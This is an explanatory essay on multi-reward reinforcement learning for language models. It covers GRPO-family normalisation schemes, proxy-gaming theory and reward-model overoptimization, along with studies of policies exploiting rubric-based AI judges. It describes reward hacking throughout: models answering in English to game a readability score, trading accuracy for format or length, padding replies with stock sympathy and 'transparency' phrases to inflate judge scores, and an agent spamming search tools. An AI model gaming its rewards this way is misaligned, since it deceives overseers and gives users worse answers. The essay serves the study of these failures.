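The model trained with GRPO learned to raise its Japanese readability score by answering in simple English, because the score penalises difficult Japanese words and an English sentence has none. Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, has the same bias, because dividing every advantage by the same number doesn't change which reward term the advantages follow.

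Translation into Chinese produced a similar failure. The share of output that wasn't in Chinese rose from 14.7% to 68.7% with GRPO and fell to 5.6% with MO-GRPO. But when the researchers added a large penalty for output in the wrong language, GRPO's share fell to 1.2%. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o-mini, the GRPO model then beat the untrained one 71.5% of the time, up from 33.2%. MO-GRPO had reached 71.7% without the penalty. Fixing the faulty readability score therefore worked about as well as rescaling.

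The bias doesn't always do damage. With Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model, GRPO made the Japanese translations more readable at no cost in accuracy.

Rescaling can also keep training from improving either reward much. In a third experiment, one reward came from a reward model that tends to prefer long replies, and the other favoured replies close to a reference length. GRPO raised the first at the expense of the second. MO-GRPO barely changed either, which Ichihara and colleagues consider the right result when two goals conflict and both matter. That result might disappoint a designer who hoped to make a model kinder without making it less accurate.

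They also got good translations by measuring each reward's average and spread once, before training, and using those values throughout. The important thing seems to be a sensible scale, and standardising within each group is just one way to get it. They note that fixed values could work badly if the scores vary a lot between kinds of text, and that equal influence is the wrong aim when one goal matters more or one reward model is less reliable.

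### Different totals with the same advantage

Adding the rewards before normalizing them also loses information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, shows this with two replies and two yes-or-no rewards, which we can take to be accuracy and empathy. If the replies total 0 and 1, each is 0.5 from the average. If they total 0 and 2, each is 1 from the average, but the standard deviation also doubles. Dividing the distance by the standard deviation therefore gives advantages of about −0.71 and 0.71 in both cases, and totals of 1 and 2 give the same result. So a reply that is better than the other on both accuracy and empathy is reinforced no more than one that is better on empathy alone.

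GDPO standardises each term separately, as MO-GRPO does, and then adds the results. Totals of 0 and 1 still give −0.71 and 0.71, but totals of 0 and 2 now give −1.41 and 1.41. GDPO then standardises these sums across the whole batch of prompts, which stops the updates from growing as a designer adds terms. This last step uses the same average and standard deviation for every group, so it preserves the difference between the two cases.

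GDPO can also give different advantages to replies with equal total rewards. Suppose one reply is accurate but cold, two are kind but wrong, and a fourth is neither accurate nor kind. GRPO gives each of the first three an advantage of 0.50. Before its last step, GDPO gives the accurate reply 0.63 and the kind ones 0.37, because it gives more credit for the quality that is rarer in the group, which may not be the one that matters most. If two replies had been accurate and only one kind, the kind but wrong reply would have got 0.63.

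Liu and colleagues also say that GDPO would give nonzero advantages to three replies that each have a total reward of 1. This is wrong for two equally weighted yes-or-no rewards. Each reply earns exactly one of the two points, so its standardised scores cancel and its advantage is zero, as in GRPO.

They compared the two algorithms on using software tools and on mathematics. The software tasks rewarded correct calls and correct format, while the mathematics tasks rewarded right answers and staying within 4,000 tokens. AIME is a mathematics competition for school students.

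| Model and task | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, tools | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, tools | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, AIME | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, AIME | Over the length limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, AIME | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
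| DeepSeek-R1-7B, AIME | Over the length limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

GDPO did better in most comparisons, though on easier mathematics the larger models scored about the same with either algorithm. Both algorithms trained the models to be brief, and on AIME GDPO's advantage was mostly that this reduced accuracy less than it did with GRPO. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation didn't help. On the tools task, the small model trained that way reached 29.3% accuracy and never produced the correct format.

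### When one goal is much easier

The mathematics runs had a further problem that GDPO didn't solve. In the first 100 or so training steps, the models learned to keep nearly every answer within the length limit, and the share of correct answers fell. Shortening an answer is easier than getting a competition problem right. When Liu and colleagues cut the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong AIME answers from the 7B model changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, and it rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25.

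One possible reason is how GRPO calculates advantages. If every answer in a group is wrong, the total rewards differ only because of length. Halving the weight on length then halves both the differences between the totals and their standard deviation, so GRPO produces the same advantages at any weight above zero. This can't be the whole explanation, because reweighting also did little under GDPO, where the weight still affects the advantages in such a group. Another reason is that the policy can shorten its answer to almost any problem, so training can increase the length reward on nearly all of them.

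Liu and colleagues got better results from gating the reward, so that only correct answers could earn the point for length, than from changing the weights. With GDPO, the gate raised the 7B model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, but the share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, and the share of overlong answers rose from 2.1% to 29.2%. Changing the weights also had more predictable effects with the gate in place, and lowering the weight on length steadily produced more long answers.

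Sympathetic phrasing may be a similarly easy goal when it is rewarded alongside accuracy on a hard medical question, though this is an inference, since these experiments rewarded length and format, not tone. Suppose someone asks whether two unusual medicines are safe together, and the policy gets this right one time in ten but can open any reply with a sentence of sympathy. In a group of eight replies, there is a 43% chance that all eight are wrong, in which case only empathy separates their rewards. GRPO would then apply the empathy term at full strength, even if the designer had given it a weight of 0.01.

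A gate would prevent this, but the policy would then get no reward for kindness when it can't answer correctly, which may be when a frightened person needs kindness most. The designer could let an honest "I don't know, please ask a pharmacist" pass the gate, but the policy might then give that reply to questions it could have answered.

### Weights that change during training

A model may score well on one reward term early and still score poorly on another at the end, so several methods adjust the weights during training. They differ mainly in the signal they use to determine when a term needs more weight.

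In *Dynamic Reward Adjustment in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Counselor Reflection Generation*, Min, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to write reflections, in which a counsellor says back to clients what they seem to think and feel. They rewarded reflection quality, fluency and coherence. Their method, DynaOpt, adjusts the weights on these rewards during training. It uses a bandit algorithm, which tries several options and comes to favour those that have earned higher rewards. At intervals, the bandit raises one weight or leaves them all unchanged. The bandit's own reward is the total improvement in all three scores on a separate set of prompts.

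DynaOpt raised the reflection score by 7.8% over a model trained only by supervised fine-tuning, while equal fixed weights raised it by 4.5%. Fluency and coherence rose slightly less with DynaOpt than with equal weights. Two experts in this style of counselling gave DynaOpt's reflections 32.1 out of 100 and those from equal weights 28.3. Restating the client's words earns 50 on their scale, so neither model reflected well. The choice of payoff is also risky because the score for a term that is easy to game will improve quickly, and the bandit may respond by giving that term more weight.

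*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses spread instead, because GDPO standardises each term and so magnifies small differences between replies. Once the policy has nearly mastered a term, the differences that remain may be noise. In an example with four replies, standardising turns differences of 0.05 in a nearly mastered term into 1.41, almost as large as the 1.73 for a real difference in the other term. The magnified differences are enough to reverse the order of two replies.

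SAW sets each term's weight in proportion to its standard deviation divided by its average over the whole batch. If empathy averages 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and accuracy averages 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.49, accuracy gets about 96% of the weight. Adding SAW to GDPO raised accuracy on a tools test from 33.8% to 34.0% for one model and from 35.6% to 36.6% for a larger one. The gains are small, but SAW adds less than 3% to the training time, whereas the gradient-based method that He and colleagues compared it with more than doubled it. They acknowledge that adding a constant to a score changes its weight. A judge who scores empathy from 1 to 5 would give it less weight than one who scores the same replies from 0 to 4.

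A more direct sign is how far a term is from its maximum. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, standardise each term and then multiply its weight by

(1 − s)^γ

where s is the term's average score in the batch, on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 the highest. The designer chooses γ, and a larger value takes more weight from a nearly mastered term. Suppose empathy averages 0.9, accuracy averages 0.4 and γ is 0.75. The multipliers are 0.18 and 0.68, so accuracy counts 3.8 times as much.

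The multipliers can change whether training encourages or discourages a particular reply. For example, a kind but wrong reply might have standardised scores of 1.5 for empathy and −0.5 for accuracy. With equal fixed weights, the scores add up to 1.0 and training encourages the reply, but the multipliers reduce the total to −0.07, so training slightly discourages it. In this example, the total becomes negative once γ passes about 0.61.

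In mathematics tests with rewards for accuracy and brevity, this method (SA-MRPO) averaged 49.9% accuracy, compared with 47.4% for SAW and 42.6% for GDPO. The untrained model scored 47.8%, with answers more than twice as long as SA-MRPO's. Each method had only two or three training runs, and results varied by about two points between runs, so the lead over SAW may be due to chance.

Wang, Chen and colleagues also tested faulty scores by setting about 30% of the length rewards to zero regardless of the real length. False zeros lower a term's average and can widen its spread, so a term the policy has mastered looks as if it still needs training. Compared with clean runs, the share of right answers fell by 5.9 points with GDPO, just over 2 points with SAW and SA-MRPO, and 10.2 points with DVAO, a method that adjusts weights by variance. The drop with DVAO erased nearly all the gain from training.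 These were single runs. An empathy judge could cause a similar error without any random faults. If it never gave more than 0.7, SA-MRPO would keep treating empathy as unfinished even after the policy could improve no further.

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps GRPO's plain sum of terms but divides by a different number. For two terms with correlation ρ, that number is √(2 + 2ρ), regardless of their spreads. This still scales all the advantages in a group by the same factor, so the relative influence of the terms does not change. In the earlier example, accuracy and empathy would still have correlations of 0.24 and 0.97 with the advantage.

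This changes how much each group counts in the update. For the same difference in totals, the advantage is more than four times as large when the correlation between the terms is −0.9 as when it is 0.9. Prompts on which accuracy and empathy conflict would therefore count for more. A 7B model trained this way averaged 51.5% on four programming tests, compared with 48.9% for GDPO and 47.3% for GRPO. In a test of agents that had to finish tasks while resisting malicious instructions, the smallest model's combined score rose from 60.1% with GRPO to 89.6% with this method, but the largest model's fell from 80.3% to 79.6%.

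Hu and colleagues warn that their normalisation "does not correct biased or misspecified rewards", and the same is true of the other repairs, because they all start from the judge's scores. If a judge scores "You must be devastated" above a reply that recognises the daughter's relief, rescaling the empathy term keeps that preference and can even strengthen it. Suppose the replies' empathy scores differ by only 0.02, because some contain a stock phrase. That difference would hardly matter beside accuracy in a plain sum, but after standardising, the stock phrase could count as much as getting the answer right.

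## Why added reward terms get gamed

Even when rescaling gives each reward term the influence its designer intended, a higher total doesn't guarantee a better reply. The policy can also raise the total by writing replies that score higher than they should, and each added term changes which replies those are.

### When a proxy is safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of proxy gaming. They compare the proxy with a true reward, which scores exactly what the designer wants. The two rewards are "hackable" if there are policies π and π′ for which

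J_true(π) > J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′)

where J is a policy's average reward. Moving from π to π′ would then raise the proxy and lower the true value. If no such policies exist, the proxy is safe, because an increase in the proxy can never come with a loss of true value, whatever path training takes.

A proxy is safe if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. It is also trivially safe if either the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same score. Skalse and colleagues prove that these are the only safe cases when a policy can choose actions at random with any probabilities, as a language model does.

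A proxy reward can rank every reply correctly and still favor a worse policy. Suppose three possible replies have true values of 1, 0.6 and 0 and proxy scores of 1, 0.4 and 0. Always giving the middle reply has a true value of 0.6 and a proxy score of 0.4, while a coin flip between the best and worst replies averages 0.5 on both. Switching to the coin flip therefore raises the proxy score and lowers the true value. With the other two scores fixed at 1 and 0, the only way to prevent every such reversal is to score the middle reply at exactly 0.6, which makes the proxy identical to the true reward.

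The result still holds for policies that are close to the best according to the proxy or that nearly always choose the same action. It doesn't hold for a finite list of policies, for which Skalse and colleagues proved that there is always a safe proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. In one of their examples, a person wants a robot to clean three rooms and values the rooms equally. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe even though it omits the kitchen. A reward for the attic alone is unsafe because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the proof had overlooked, which excludes lists made only of two behaviours mixed in different proportions.

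A hackable proxy won't necessarily do harm. In the three-reply example, training with a drift penalty shifts probability towards replies with higher proxy scores. Those replies are also better, so the true value rises too, and training never makes the harmful switch. Skalse and colleagues warn that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls their standard for a safe proxy too restrictive. I read the theorem as ruling out a blanket guarantee of safety. Whether a particular reward does harm depends on which replies it ranks wrongly and whether training finds them.

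### Right measures, wrong weights

A reward that measures every quality perfectly can still misrank replies if its weights are wrong. Suppose the true weights on accuracy and empathy are 0.6 and 0.4, but the designer uses 0.4 and 0.6. The three replies about antibiotics then score as follows.

| Reply | Accuracy | Empathy | True value | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, cold | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
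| B: half-corrects, fairly kind | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C: comforting, wrong | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.46 | 0.64 |

Moving from A to C raises the proxy from 0.46 to 0.64 and lowers the true value from 0.64 to 0.46, even though no judge made a mistake and the policy didn't exploit a loophole.

Trading accuracy for empathy improves the true value only if each point of empathy gained means giving up less than 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, points of accuracy. The same trade raises the proxy as long as the loss is below 0.6/0.4, or 1.5 points. Any trade between those two limits is proxy gaming, because it raises the proxy while lowering the true value. Moving from A to C falls in this range, since it gives up exactly 1 point of accuracy per point of empathy. If the designer had weighted accuracy at 0.55 and empathy at 0.45, the upper limit would have been 0.82 and A would have kept its lead. Small errors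 in the weights therefore do harm only when the available trades fall in a narrow range.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) calls this error misweighting and gives the example of a traffic system that must balance travel time against acceleration, which affects carbon emissions. The paper also tests proxies that measure a concept wrongly or over too small an area. By Skalse and colleagues' count, optimising the proxy lowered the true reward in five of the paper's nine settings.

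Language models trained on mathematics show a related failure. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave equal weight to a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. Between training steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, as the policy learned to write short, correctly formatted answers that were wrong.

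A short, tidy, correct answer would have earned still more, so the best policy under this reward was a good one, but training got stuck before reaching it. Yuan and colleagues explain that once wrong answers fill most groups, GRPO has few correct ones to reinforce. Across three sets of test problems, the accuracy of one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, fell from 55.9% to 37.5% after training. Their remedy raises the weight of terms that are lagging, unstable or no longer improving, and it brought accuracy to 60.7%. Yet the plain average of the three scores was 75.4 with fixed weights and 66.8 with the remedy, so choosing a model by the weighting used in training would have meant choosing the less accurate one. With a weaker starting model, fixed weights raised accuracy from 8.5% to 15.9%, so equal weighting doesn't always reduce accuracy.

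### Reply D

The scores themselves can also be wrong. Suppose the policy writes a fourth reply to the person with flu:

> To be fully transparent, I want to be open with you about my reasoning. I'm so sorry you're going through this, and your feelings are completely valid. Antibiotics help many people feel better, though everyone is different.

The reply claims to be transparent without giving any evidence, and its sympathy would fit almost any message. Its true values are 0.4 for accuracy, 0.2 for transparency and 0.3 for empathy. An AI judge that responds to the stock phrases scores it 0.4 for accuracy and 0.9 for both transparency and empathy. The other three replies keep their transparency score of 0.5. The gate in the table adds the transparency and empathy scores only if accuracy is at least 0.8.

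| Rule | A | B | C | D as scored | D with true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Product | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Gate on accuracy | 1.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

D scores highest under the weighted sum, the product and the harmonic mean. The last two are meant to penalize replies with uneven scores, but D's inflated scores make it look balanced. Under the weighted sum, the correct answer, A, was slightly above the average of the three original replies. Adding D raises the average to 0.58, which puts A below it, so training makes the correct answer less likely.

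The accuracy gate excludes D as long as the accuracy check is sound. If D's confident wording led the checker to score its accuracy at 0.8, D would earn 2.6 and easily beat A. The gate also doesn't exclude an accurate reply padded with the same phrases. That reply would do less harm, but its transparency and empathy scores would still be inflated.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that a model trained with GRPO on legal questions began to write longer answers with more citations and legal jargon. Its score for looking lawyerly rose from 0.84 to 0.98, but its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points, so the lawyerly style was not a sign of sound legal reasoning. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only four of its earlier mistakes. The paper describes the behaviour as strategic abstention, so part of the loss may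 come from the model avoiding an answer.

### What the reward leaves out

D raises scores for qualities that the reward tries to measure. Other qualities may have no score, such as telling the person with flu when to see a doctor. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens to omitted qualities when scored and omitted qualities compete for the same limited resources.

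"Consequences of Misaligned AI" (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proves that if optimisation converges, it drives every quality omitted from the proxy reward to its minimum. If an omitted quality were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a rewarded quality. That would raise the proxy reward, so the agent could not yet have reached the highest score.

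Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. If all four start at 5, their total value is 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, maximizing it raises both to about 7.1 and reduces the other two to zero. The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total value falls from 20 to 14.1.

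Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, each further increase in a quality must bring less benefit or use more resources, and some omitted quality must be able to fall far enough. These results depend on qualities competing for resources. In a chat assistant they compete somewhat, since a reply has limited space and a model has limited capacity, but many good qualities need almost none of either. With a drift penalty, an omitted quality that doesn't compete with the rewarded ones can stay near its starting level.

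Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt a 1991 result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that people shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. In the AI version, each quality's effective weight is

λ·(reward weight) + (1 − λ)·(true weight)

where λ is how far the reward, instead of the designer's real aims, drives the model's behaviour. A quality without a reward term gets only the second part.

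Suppose accuracy, empathy and safety advice each have a true weight of 1, λ is 0.5, and the benefit grows with the square root of effort. Effort then divides in proportion to the squares of the effective weights.

| Reward weights | Accuracy | Empathy | Safety advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal division of effort | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 for accuracy, 1 for empathy | 44% | 44% | 11% |
| The same, plus 1 for safety advice | 33% | 33% | 33% |
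| The same, plus 3 for safety advice | 17% | 17% | 67% |

Adding the missing term at the right weight fixes the problem completely, but tripling that weight takes half the effort away from accuracy. Effort depends on how the reward weights compare with one another. A measured quality whose reward weight is above its true weight therefore doesn't always get too much effort, although Wang and Huang state that it does. If we raised accuracy's reward weight to 1.1 in the last row, it would still get only about 18% of the effort.

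Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. If the agent can leave the omitted qualities unchanged, any increase in a correct partial reward is a real improvement. Otherwise, the designer can keep updating the proxy to include whatever currently matters most. This works in their model if the agent doesn't waste resources or change the world too much between updates.

### True quality rises, then falls

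A proxy that works well early in training can stop working later. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Having people judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller reward models. They then trained policies against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold one.

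The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, the gold score closely followed

R(d) = d·(α − β·ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β is not the strength of the drift penalty). Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at ln d = α/β − 1. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, true quality peaks at a KL divergence of about 7 and is back where it started at about 55. If a better reward model lowers β to 0.4, the peak moves to about 20. In the experiments, β did fall as the reward models grew.

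Random scoring errors alone don't explain the decline. If quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve, the share of each proxy gain that is real is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If a judge's errors vary as much as the real differences in empathy, true empathy rises half as much as the score, but it keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in true quality mainly to training that pushes the policy towards text unlike anything the reward model was trained on. For example, a reward model trained mostly on cases where longer answers were better may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

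They also found that a drift penalty worked like stopping training early. It didn't improve true quality for a given amount of drift, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Later work keeps the basic picture but makes the curve less universal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods that learn directly from preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much drift a given amount of preference data can support. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

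√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K passes about ln M, more drift brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Data helps slowly. By this formula, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about a quarter. Their experiments also used a reward model in place of people, so neither they nor Gao and colleagues measured the gap between a reward model and human judgement.

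*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) stresses that an imperfect proxy doesn't always make true quality rise and then fall. An empathy judge that scores every reply 0.2 too high does no harm, because the replies keep the same ranking. The paper cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which true quality can also improve throughout, decline immediately, or decline and then recover. The legal model seems to have declined early, so designers who expect the start of training to be safe may be wrong. Its accuracy on a small test set was 50% at step 15, 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, out of 476 steps.

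### Rare, enormous scores

A drift penalty is supposed to keep the policy close to text that the judge can score reliably. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that it can fail when scoring errors are heavy-tailed, which means that extreme errors are rare but not rare enough. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

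Suppose a judge has a bug that gives one strange reply a score of 1,000, when ordinary replies score around 0. The reference model writes that reply once in a million times. A policy that writes it 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, raises its average score by about 10. The KL divergence is only

0.01·ln(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99·ln(0.99) ≈ 0.08

The penalty is very small, even though 99% of replies are no better than before and the rest are nonsense. With heavy-tailed scores, a policy can repeat this with larger and larger errors, and the average score can grow without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero.

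The drift penalty works if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that, in this case, weakening the penalty lets true quality grow without limit, as long as quality has no upper bound. They then examined two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed, and searched for text with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring text they found in 1% of outputs would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. Their search wasn't exhaustive, but they found no sign that these models had the problem.

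A different penalty can also help. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which imposes a much larger penalty for making a very rare reply common. At order 2, a common setting, the penalty for the strange reply in the example would be 4.6 instead of 0.08. The paper proves that limiting this divergence prevents unbounded scores for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards.

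The simplest protection is to limit the accuracy, transparency and empathy scores to between 0 and 1, so that no single reply can earn 1,000. Without a limit, one extreme score can do damage in GRPO even though the algorithm standardises rewards. In a group of eight, the reply with the extreme score gets an advantage of about 2.6 and the other seven all get about −0.4, whether they are right or wrong.

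Limits don't stop reply D, whose scores never exceed 0.9, because the errors there depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues show that this can ruin optimisation even when the errors are light-tailed and average out to zero at every level of quality. Suppose a judge scores excellent and terrible replies exactly but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores then go to mediocre replies whose errors happened to be large and positive. Kwa and colleagues think some dependence of errors on quality explains why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall even though reward models appear to be light-tailed.

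### When another term helps

One reason to add reward terms is the hope that several scores are harder to game than one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives this some support. The survey traces proxy gaming partly to compression, in which very different replies receive the same score. A new term can separate replies that the old reward could not tell apart.

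*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a simple condition for this to work. Gaming one quality doesn't pay if

weighted gain on the gamed quality < total weighted loss on the others

The wrongly weighted reward scored C 0.18 higher than A. Adding a safety term with a weight of 0.3, on which A scores 1.0 and C scores 0.1, raises A's reward by 0.27 relative to C's. This closes the loophole, since A now scores 0.09 higher than C.

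The safety term does much less against D. Under the same reward, D originally beats A by 0.24, and it still wins by 0.21 if it adds "please stay safe" and the judge gives it 0.9 for safety. The term works against C because C does badly on safety and the judge detects this, but D can earn most of the new reward by adding three words.

Earlier experiments fit this pattern. PERM's bystander score reduced fawning because fawning replies scored lower on it, whereas the self-help chatbot's repetition penalty prevented only one way of giving too much comfort. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that adding a correction for length didn't stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

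A new reward term can also open a loophole. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) adds a reward for varied solutions to mathematics problems, designed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. The paper still warns that the model may increase variety at the expense of correctness, because variety is much easier to achieve than correctness on hard problems. An empathy reward has the same weakness on difficult questions, where a sympathetic sentence is easier to produce than a correct answer.

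*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about failed training runs, describes a project in which a search agent's reward failed in two ways. The agent spammed its search tools when the reward had no terms for its behaviour. A reward that summed five components climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma then made the reward depend on correctness, which is the same idea as an accuracy gate.

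Using several reward terms also protects less against gaming when one judge scores them all. If three scores have independent errors of about 0.2, their average has an error of about 0.12. If the same stock phrase inflates all three by 0.2, the average is still off by 0.2. D gets two false scores from one mistake the judge makes about wording, so a separate check of transparency, such as looking up the cited source, would probably help more than asking the same judge another question.

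Parris (2026), in *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity*, proposes protecting the admission of uncertainty from such trades by giving it its own channel, so that a model doesn't lose reward when raters find its honest doubt annoying. Parris hasn't tested the proposal and acknowledges that it could encourage excessive hedging. The separate channel would also be only as reliable as its scoring, and a phrase such as "to be fully transparent" would still earn points there.

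Designers can check for some of this before training by handwriting a few replies like D that do only the minimum needed to satisfy the new term. If the complete reward scores these replies above an honest one, more training is likely to make such replies more common.

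## How models exploit AI judges that score against a rubric

Reply D is made up, but in 2026 several research groups trained models against AI judges with rubrics and recorded what the judges mistakenly rewarded. Most of this work is on medicine and science, where a judge's mistakes are easier to establish than they would be for empathy.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

A single overall grade from an AI judge doesn't show why a reply earned it. A rubric breaks the grade into criteria that people can read and correct. Yuan and colleagues chose a rubric for Kardia-R1 partly because earlier empathy rewards based on learned preferences or sentence similarity gave little sign of whether a model had understood the user. Having experts write rubrics is slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model write a separate one for each prompt.

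The judge marks each criterion as met (g = 1) or unmet (g = 0). Each criterion has a weight w, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. The reward adds up the weights of the good qualities a reply has and the faults it avoids, then divides by the total weight:

R = [Σ_good w·g + Σ_faults |w|·(1 − g)] / Σ|w|

Suppose a rubric for the person with flu gives 5 points for saying that antibiotics don't work against flu, 3 for acknowledging the user's feelings and 2 for stating uncertainty. It also lists promising that the tablets will help as a fault with a weight of −5, and a reply that avoids this fault earns 5 points. Reply A, the cold correction, states the fact and avoids the fault, for a reward of 10/15, or 0.67. Reply D makes no outright promise, so even a strict judge gives it 5/15, or 0.33. A lenient judge also accepts "your feelings are completely valid" as acknowledgement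 and "everyone is different" as a statement of uncertainty, which raises D's reward to 0.67, the same as the correct answer's.

### Credits that other judges reject

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) measured how much of a model's improvement came from this kind of leniency. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each subject, they trained one copy against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another against a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the replies with the same rubrics but had no influence on training. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of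 both.

Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit on 300 test prompts per subject, and calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected. Under the weak judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. In medicine, 14B and 32B models trained against the weak judge showed much the same rise as the 7B model.

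Part of this rise could happen without any gaming. Every judge makes some random mistakes, and once real improvements become rare, those mistakes account for a larger share of new credits. But random mistakes would remove credits about as often as they added them, so they would not explain why the weak judge's total score kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and had slipped to 0.36 by step 450, so training with the weak judge did improve the model before gaming became dominant.

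Results on HealthBench, a separate test made up of health conversations with physician-written rubrics, support this. The score of the model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.21 to 0.29 by step 200, then fell to 0.28. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.32 and stayed there.

The panel can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with human experts on about 3,200 marks per subject. Their score weights passes and failures equally, and 100 means perfect agreement. The panel members scored 79 to 81, the strong judge 80 and the weak judge 75 to 76. The strong judge matched the experts as well as the panel did, so some of the credits the panel rejected in its runs may have been correct.

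Asking three frontier models to grade every criterion is also expensive, but the researchers found a cheaper warning sign in the policy itself. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. When training goes well, the two probabilities converge. Under the weak judge, they stopped converging within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, while the training judge's score gave no sign that training should stop.

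### Three kinds of mistake

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model explain each of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria and sorted the explanations into three groups of similar size:

- In 36% of cases, the judge accepted part of a requirement. A criterion might ask for at least three examples, each explained, and the judge would accept several examples without the explanations.
- In 35%, the judge treated something implied as if the reply had stated it. It might credit a recommendation although the reply never gave the required reason for it.
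- In 29%, the judge accepted a loose match, such as a related concept or a remark on the right topic that didn't make the specific claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same. The grading instructions told both judges to give credit only if a reply met every part of a criterion, but that wasn't enough to prevent the first kind of mistake.

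The experiment didn't cover empathy or transparency, but the same mistakes are easy to imagine there. The examples in this table are invented.

| Mistake | "Acknowledges the user's feelings" | "States its uncertainty" |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a part | A daughter writes of loss and relief, and the reply mentions only the loss | "Some of this is uncertain", without saying which part |
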